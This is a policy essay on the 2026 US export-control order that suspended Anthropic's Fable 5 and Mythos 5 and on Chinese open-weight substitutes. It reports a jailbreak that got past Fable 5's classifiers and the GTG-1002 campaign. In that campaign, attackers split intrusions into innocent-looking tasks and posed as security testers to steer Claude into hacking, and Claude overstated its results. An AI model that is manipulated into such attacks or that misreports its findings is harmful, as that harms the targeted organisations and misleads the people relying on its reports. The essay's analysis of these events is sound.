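# Restricting access to closed US AI models while Chinese open-weight models trail by months

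## Closed models, open-weight models and the legal means of restricting access

An access restriction is a rule that limits who may use an AI model running on someone else's servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed an unusually wide one. It ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to obtain export licences before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the same time, Chinese companies were publishing models that anyone can download and keep. National Law Review reported that summer that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model evaluator, had put one of these models about eight months behind American models in May and another about six months behind in July. Foreigners who lose access to a US model can therefore still use a somewhat weaker Chinese one, which cannot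 be withdrawn once they have downloaded it.

How much a restriction can achieve under that condition depends heavily on the lag, the time between when a closed model first reaches a level of capability and when an open-weight model matches it. The lag is measured against the frontier, the best capability of any model at a given date. Counting models that developers have built but not released would put the frontier further ahead, so a lag measured against only released models is, if anything, too short.

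### How the two kinds of model reach their users

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes only a server with enough memory to hold the weights and enough chips to do the arithmetic.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests through an app or an API (an interface by which one program calls another) to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud partner. The model runs there, and only its reply is sent back. Since requests arrive through accounts, the company can refuse one because of who sent it, where it came from or what it is about. The company can also withdraw the model from all users at once.

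The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for download. The Beijing company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell the model with almost no conditions. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own or rented chips with no connection to Z.ai. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. They can also quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. If Z.ai deleted its copy, every other copy would still work, and any holder could post it again.

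Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, because the large ones need expensive machines. A government can shut down a host within its jurisdiction, but, unlike with a closed model, it cannot stop another host elsewhere from offering the same weights.

The table lists the Chinese models that matter most to the argument and the closed American models that evaluators and leaderboards set beside them.

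| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | By May 2026, when CAISI rated it |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Mid-June 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | After GLM-5.2, by September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026; weights promised by 27 July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | After Kimi K3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | February 2026 |
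| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic (US) | June 2026, days before the order of 12 June |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI (US) | By mid-July 2026 |

The lag is shorter when measured to Kimi K3's launch as a hosted service than when measured to the day people could download the model. Until Moonshot released the weights, Moonshot or Beijing could have switched K3 off like any other hosted service.

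### What a government can restrict

A government that wants to keep AI capability from foreigners can restrict access to chips, rented computing power, model weights or hosted models. American officials have tried all four, and their legal authority is much stronger for some than for others.

Chip exports are legally easier to restrict than access to models because chips are physical goods. The US has controlled exports of advanced chips since October 2022, though it has often changed the rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China to case-by-case review. Chip controls limit what a rival can build, but they don't directly restrict who uses an American model.

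Export controls are harder to apply to rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import the chips could rent capacity on them in data centres outside China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The export regulator had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and describes it as widely cited. But in November 2026 the regulator imposed a licence requirement on chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

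Model weights are a file, which a developer exports by placing a copy in a foreign data centre or giving one to a foreign partner. Whoever holds the file has the model permanently, so a control on weights has to stop an unwanted transfer the first time.

Using a hosted model does not transfer its weights. The user sends a question and receives text. Under the regulator's earlier reasoning about rented computers, it is hard to see what the developer has exported, and this is the weakness in any attempt to restrict access through export law. Access still matters particularly to rival developers because they can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's ability. Distillation requires the outputs but not the weights.

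### Exports, deemed exports and is-informed letters

The authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act empowers the President to regulate exports of technology and certain activities of US persons, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an entry with a code.

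An export sends an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and the item remains subject to American rules. The rules also cover transfers within one foreign country, a category that BIS extended in its November 2026 rule to include simply changing from a permitted use to a forbidden one. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export. If a model's weights are controlled technology, an AI company may need a licence before it can let an engineer in California open the file, if that engineer is a foreign citizen without permanent residence.

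An exporter can need a licence because the item is listed for that destination, or because of who will use it and for what. The second kind of control also covers unlisted items, and it gives BIS its quickest instrument, the is-informed letter. With this letter, the bureau can notify one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule or holding a comment period. Nvidia, the chip designer, received one on 9 April 2025 about the H20 chip it had been selling to China, and took a charge of $5.5 billion. According to National Law Review, the only public record of the letter is Nvidia's filing to investors, and the government published nothing when it reversed its position that July. The June 2026 orders to Anthropic were also is-informed letters.

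Export officials have long worried about what they call foreign availability, especially for software. If a comparable item exists outside US control, restricting the American one makes US sellers lose customers but denies buyers little. The first serious attempt to control AI model weights included an answer to this worry in its text.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the argument about the rule concerned the worldwide licensing system it would have set up for chips. But the rule also created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, for the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses.

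King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes entry 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, so a model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of covered models anywhere in the world. Those with headquarters in 18 allied countries and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could use an exception if they stored the weights under strict security. BIS would apply a presumption of denial for end users from other countries. The rule was more relaxed on deemed exports, and let companies from those 18 countries disclose controlled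 technology to foreign nationals who were their permanent regular employees.

Open-weight models of any size were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also noted. In January 2025 this second exemption freed no closed models from control, since nobody knew of an open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations. But if open-weight models matched each closed model about six months after its release, the rule would cover at most the closed models released in the previous six months. This is a sensible way to write foreign availability into law, though it also means that a control on weights restricts very little when the lag is short.

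BIS also used a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US law if their makers used American technology, to extend entry 4E091 to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR. The entry also covered foreign models modified by fine-tuning or quantisation. On paper, a Chinese developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed an American licence to move it, but could have avoided the control by publishing the weights. The control did not apply to a person in Paris using a hosted model, because she never receives any weights.

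### From non-enforcement to repeal

Commerce never enforced the weights control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised to formally rescind and replace the rule. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though, so for eighteen months the US had a worldwide licence requirement for model weights that was legally in effect but unenforced.

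GAO reviewed the press release at the request of someone who wanted to know whether Commerce should have notified Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike it down by a special procedure. Commerce argued that the press release only started a process and was not a final decision. GAO agreed about the planned rescission, for which Commerce had taken none of the necessary steps. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule was definitive, applied to everyone subject to that rule, and suspended their obligations in practice. GAO therefore concluded on 12 May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, but the decision did not restore enforcement.

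The Act exempts rules "of particular applicability", which GAO interprets as rules addressed to an identified entity and fitted to its circumstances. GAO found that the press release was not exempt because it applied to all exporters. An is-informed letter to a single AI developer would probably be exempt, and would therefore avoid this form of congressional review as well as public comment.

Commerce had committed to issuing the replacement in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, but issued it seven weeks late. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect the same day. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad have been removed, and Morrison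 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also lists the entry among the deletions. Commerce can therefore no longer revive the weights control overnight by starting to enforce it, as some had warned earlier in the year.

BIS did not replace it with a new entry for weights. The new rule covers chips and chip rental. The passage most relevant to models is on customer checks. It says an exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre rents to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Some conditions on weights remain elsewhere. Under the January 2026 chip rule, for example, cloud companies promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips they receive.

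No published rule yet covers the use of hosted models, so the remaining way to restrict it is the is-informed letter, whose legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to have that power. The bill has not become law. It was aimed mainly at chips, but the same doubt applies to models, since in both cases the customer uses something that never leaves the provider's premises. Mayer Brown (2026) also questions the scope of the restriction. The firm says a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, on the grounds BIS gave in June was "without precedent".

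## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later Commerce ordered it to get export licences for them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had yet put on a model. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model, its safeguards were what kept the public from using those abilities.

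### The bypass and the letter of 12 June

One of the main safeguards on Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block replies to requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a trick that got slightly past them would usually unlock nothing dangerous. The industry calls such tricks jailbreaks. A narrow one unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

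Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Accounts differ on how serious this was. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration on a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When the company later ran other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including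 its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so the order could not restrict it. If Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners who lost Fable 5 could still use Kimi K2.7 to do everything the reported bypass had made possible. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. An official might reasonably have worried that someone would extend the technique to reach the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual, and the comparison with Kimi K2.7 doesn't address that worry. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, though it expects that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

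The government has published little about its reasoning. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," but he neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had raised the matter. He attributed the order to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since a safeguard can be the best in the industry and still be too weak for the model behind it, but nobody has published the evaluation that would show whether these were too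 weak. The Washington Post reported that a bipartisan group of House members requested that analysis and asked whether Anthropic's system could do anything that other AI tools couldn't.

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), writing on Mondaq, says the deadline was 90 minutes, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

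### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed available. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so estimating where a request came from would not have been enough, and a customer's email address or payment card doesn't show citizenship. Businesses that build their own products on the models would have had to check their users too.

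American security teams therefore lost the models along with everyone else. This happened because there were no identity checks, and a later order might avoid some of it. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the outage to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. With identity checks, a developer could keep serving Americans while shutting out foreigners. It would still have to trust the documents people gave it, and multinational companies would have to stop staff who were allowed to use the model from passing its answers to colleagues who weren't.

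Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses and the same standard would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. The company had money at stake, but its objection to the standard is fair, because the mere existence of a bypass is little evidence of how dangerous a model is.

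Anthropic has since proposed a system for grading jailbreaks, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak would score low on the first measure if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing. This is close to the foreign availability test in export control, so as Chinese open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of American models would count as minor.

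### Foreign employees

The order also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, including those in the United States, so some staff could no longer lawfully use the models the company had just released. Anthropic could presumably have blocked only the employees the order covered, since an employer can look up its employees' immigration status but not its customers'.

The order affected fewer people than the phrase "foreign national" suggests. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. An engineer born in India could keep using the models with a green card, but not with a temporary work visa.

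The order's export argument is also strongest against these employees, whom Anthropic had hired to build and secure the models, and weakest against the foreign public. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the whole model, which a customer typing a question does not. Giving an engineer that access is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS applied its reasoning widely, companies could need licences even for foreign employees who only maintain AI infrastructure.

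Commerce relented on this point fairly quickly. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use it, even though it was the version with more safeguards.

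### How the restriction ended

The trusted organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, which makes sense because Anthropic could check a short list of known customers, while Fable 5 depended on safeguards that the government no longer trusted.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The table shows who could use each model over the period.

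| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | A set of US organisations, once the government had approved them |
| From 1 July | General public, with some cloud platforms to follow | Restored, though still only for selected partners |

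The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief for members of Congress. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, going by Anthropic's dates. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible". The two-week figure in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) is right only for the American organisations that regained Mythos 5 first. S&P Global counts roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations.

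Anthropic and the Congressional Research Service agree that Commerce lifted the controls on both models, although S&P Global also calls the reversal partial. Mythos 5 remained hard to get because Anthropic had never sold it to the public. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so officials kept some influence over who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Access to both models was back by 1 July, according to an update that day that didn't list which partners had it.

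Anthropic made several concessions to reach this outcome. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", to develop protocols with the government for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide some of its computing power for government testing.

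These are real gains for the government in the safety of an American product and in Washington's influence over its maker. They are much weaker evidence about whether restrictions can deny capability to foreigners. The order lasted only nineteen days, while Chinese models trail by six to eight months, and it left every older American model available abroad. Commerce ended the order long before any effect on a rival's progress could have shown up, so the episode isn't evidence that access restrictions can't slow a rival.

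### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

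The order reached well beyond that list. A paralegal in Toronto lost access to Fable 5 under a provision about hostile intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but not a precedent for such a broad order. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce could answer that an intelligence service can open an account from any country through a front company. That would justify a broad control on practical grounds, but it wouldn't show that the provision allows one.

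A bigger difficulty is that export rules apply only when someone receives an item. Commerce needed to show that a model counts as an item under the EAR and that a person who uses it over the internet has received it.

Under the rules, "technology" is information, such as a missile part's blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter doesn't identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The firm also believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the unenforced entry 4E091 covered only weights.

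Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a way round this in Lawfare a few days after the order. A model's answers, which the user does receive, might be controlled technology if they contain the information someone needs to build or use a regulated item, such as software for cyberattacks. This is the most promising theory for Commerce, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. Almost everything Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, as Rozenshtein recognises. The letter also required licences for the models themselves and didn't mention their outputs.

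That leaves the claim that letting someone use the model "releases" it to them. BIS has told companies the opposite about similar services for years. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS still had them on its website when the firm wrote. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology, and a conversation with Fable 5 doesn't reveal the model's technology either.

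Commerce's best reply is distillation, which can give a Chinese laboratory some of what it would have gained by copying the weights. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, because it has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then turn it into object code, which computers run. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a controlled release.

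The comparison isn't perfect. Large-scale distillation is a known commercial practice, and it would be much easier to argue that a rule aimed at accounts sending millions of systematic queries stops a transfer of technology. But the June order applied equally to someone who asked one question about a recipe. The critics have the stronger case under the law as BIS had explained it.

Congress has behaved as if they do. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill BIS had lobbied for. Courts don't always read much into an unenacted bill, so this is weaker evidence than BIS's own past advice.

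Harvard Law Review also looked for a better statute and found none. The Treasury's sanctions powers come closest, since they already cover some cloud services to Russia. But the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The simplest lawful route may be for BIS to list models openly. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category in the Commerce Control List, where BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models would need a licence. But listing a model wouldn't settle whether using it counts as an export.

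One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on whether using a model is an export.

### Voluntary review and the release of GPT-5.6

The government already had a gentler, voluntary procedure for reviewing advanced models when it sent the June letter. Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, which the President signed on 2 June, allows developers to show the government an advanced model up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can assess its hacking abilities. Developers and officials can also agree on trusted partners who will get the model early. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates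 no duty to obtain a licence or clearance.

OpenAI also limited access to a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and was releasing it first to a few trusted partners, whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards general release within weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the government's request.

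A staged release of this kind avoids most of the trouble Commerce had with Anthropic. It needs no theory of exports, because the developer chooses its first customers, and it doesn't take a product away from people who already depend on it. It also delays access for Americans as well as foreigners. The government needs the developer's consent, though the June letter made that easier to get. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed outside the June arrangement, and that companies now knew this.

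Anthropic, however, received the letter three days after release even though it had given the government a preview of the model and worked with American and British officials on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Kessler told the same hearing that the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, since is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy by private letter to single companies. A developer deciding whether to submit a model for review can't tell from this record how much a good result would help.

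The voluntary review framework that followed in August 2026 does not restrict open-weight models, so Chinese models remain available as substitutes. An American company may delay a hosted model for a month while US officials examine it, but a Chinese developer can publish its weights at any time and has little reason to consult those officials first.

No similar order against another hosted model appears to have followed by early December 2026. BIS sends these letters privately, so a narrow one could have gone unnoticed, but an order that forced a developer to switch off a popular model would be hard to hide. The bureau's November rule on rented computing power shows it becoming bolder about remote access. WilmerHale reads the rule as claiming authority over the service of providing computing capacity, contrary to the bureau's earlier advice. But BIS could tie that rule to exported chips,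 whereas a model hosted on a server in Virginia involves no exported item.

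## The case for restricting access

Commerce has never published a full argument for its June order, but officials, members of Congress and AI companies have each made parts of one. The strongest version has five premises:

1. The best closed models can do dangerous things that no downloadable model can do yet.
2. Hostile states use American models.
3. Keeping a new capability from attackers gives defenders a head start.
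4. Access to American models helps rival developers copy them.
5. A government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can undo a release.

If all five claims are true, the US should keep its most capable models away from at least some foreigners until defenders have had time to prepare. Few people have argued for all five. Anthropic has argued for most of them but opposed the June order.

### Capabilities that open-weight models lack

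Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, convinced many people of premise 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that Mythos proved that "AI models are now tools of global and national strategic consequence", and he expected biological risks to follow the cyber ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Even David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", who is usually sceptical of warnings about AI, described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

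There is some evidence of a gap. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models averaged twenty successes. However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the gap matters much less for an ordinary customer than for someone who has Mythos 5 or has got past the safeguards on Fable 5.

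The bypass behind the June order also may not have unlocked anything in that gap. A bipartisan letter to Lutnick asked whether unrestricted open-weight models already had the same capability and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Premise 1 needs to be checked separately for each capability the government wants to restrict, since a model can be far ahead of open-weight models at one kind of hacking and replaceable by them at another.

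### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Commerce relied mainly on premise 2. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself has published much better evidence than Commerce has that hostile states use American models.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

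The operators built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Scanning a network or checking whether a password works can look like routine security testing, so no single task revealed the whole attack. The operators also told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

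People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At the busiest times Claude received several requests a second. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

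That figure measures how much of the work Claude did. Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though the victims included high-value targets. Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were standard and open-source.

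Nearly all of this relies on Anthropic's own claims, and the company can see only how people use its own models. Announcing that spies had abused Claude was awkward for Anthropic, but it also advertised Claude's abilities.

The campaign is still good evidence for premise 2. A state-backed group chose an American model when it could have downloaded a Chinese one for free, presumably because the American one worked better. The campaign is weaker evidence that restricting access would help now. Anthropic already refused service to users in China, and the group got around that restriction. And if the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated in May 2026 also applies to hacking ability, anyone could by then download a model about as capable as the one GTG-1002 had used. A campaign run on downloaded weights would also be harder to catch. Anthropic noticed this one because it ran on Anthropic's service,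 and the company banned the accounts and warned the victims over the next ten days.

### Head starts, copying and reversibility

Premise 3 relies on the fact that attackers and defenders can both use a model to find software flaws. If a software maker gets the model first, it can fix the flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Anthropic's main example is Firefox, whose developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

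Officials usually talk about a head start over China as a whole. When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a senior official estimated that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead and said "every minute counts", according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China*. On 8 June 2026, Sacks estimated the lead at 6 to 9 months and said that "every month counts".

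Sacks, however, was arguing against an "FDA for AI", not for access restrictions. Such an agency would approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and he thought it would slow American companies down. Five days later he defended the June order, which took a new model away from American customers as well as foreign ones. The two positions are consistent only if such orders are rare and short. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, points out that Sacks has also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month of the lead is precious.

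Premise 4 has unusually broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and OpenAI and Google have joined Anthropic in condemning it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also believes that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research, which would help them even if they never trained on the outputs.

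If Chinese models are close partly because their developers learn from American ones, cutting off access would lengthen the lag. This is supporters' best reply to the objection that Chinese substitutes are too close for restrictions to work. Amodei argued in a July statement from Anthropic that distillation can't bring China level with the US but can bring it "within a few months".

Officials defended the June order chiefly as a reversible measure. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that it hoped to see the model back on general release as soon as possible, according to New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026). When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration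 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him. Diversion means that an item passes from a permitted user to a forbidden one. On this view, restricting a model by mistake is less serious than releasing one by mistake, because users lose some weeks of access but a release could do permanent damage.

But premise 5 is much more convincing for weights than for hosted models. Amodei warned that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a hosted model, in a single evening. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo the use people have already made of it, such as the attack code they have written or the answers a rival has collected for training. So for hosted models, the argument from reversibility is strong only when a few days or weeks of access would be enough to do lasting harm.

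### Three ways to restrict access

The premises support different restrictions. The widest is a worldwide ban like the one in June, which front companies can't evade by opening accounts in friendly countries. It makes most sense as an emergency measure while a developer repairs its safeguards. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. A worldwide ban fits badly with premise 3, because it also takes the model from defenders in allied countries.

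A ban by country or ownership targets the users whom supporters of restriction fear. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their flagship models in mainland China (Fortune, 2026), though no published American rule on hosted models requires this. After Anthropic found that Chinese companies were getting round its ban through subsidiaries in other countries, it extended the ban in September 2025 to any organisation that companies from unsupported regions control, including through direct or indirect ownership of more than 50 per cent. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen therefore loses access to Claude, even though a locally owned competitor can still use it.

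Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the ownership rule mainly by Chinese law, which can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic also wanted to make distillation harder. Premises 2 and 4 support restricting access by ownership, but this second design works only if the developer can tell who its customers are. Anthropic announced the rule less than two weeks before it detected GTG-1002, whose operators had lied about who they were.

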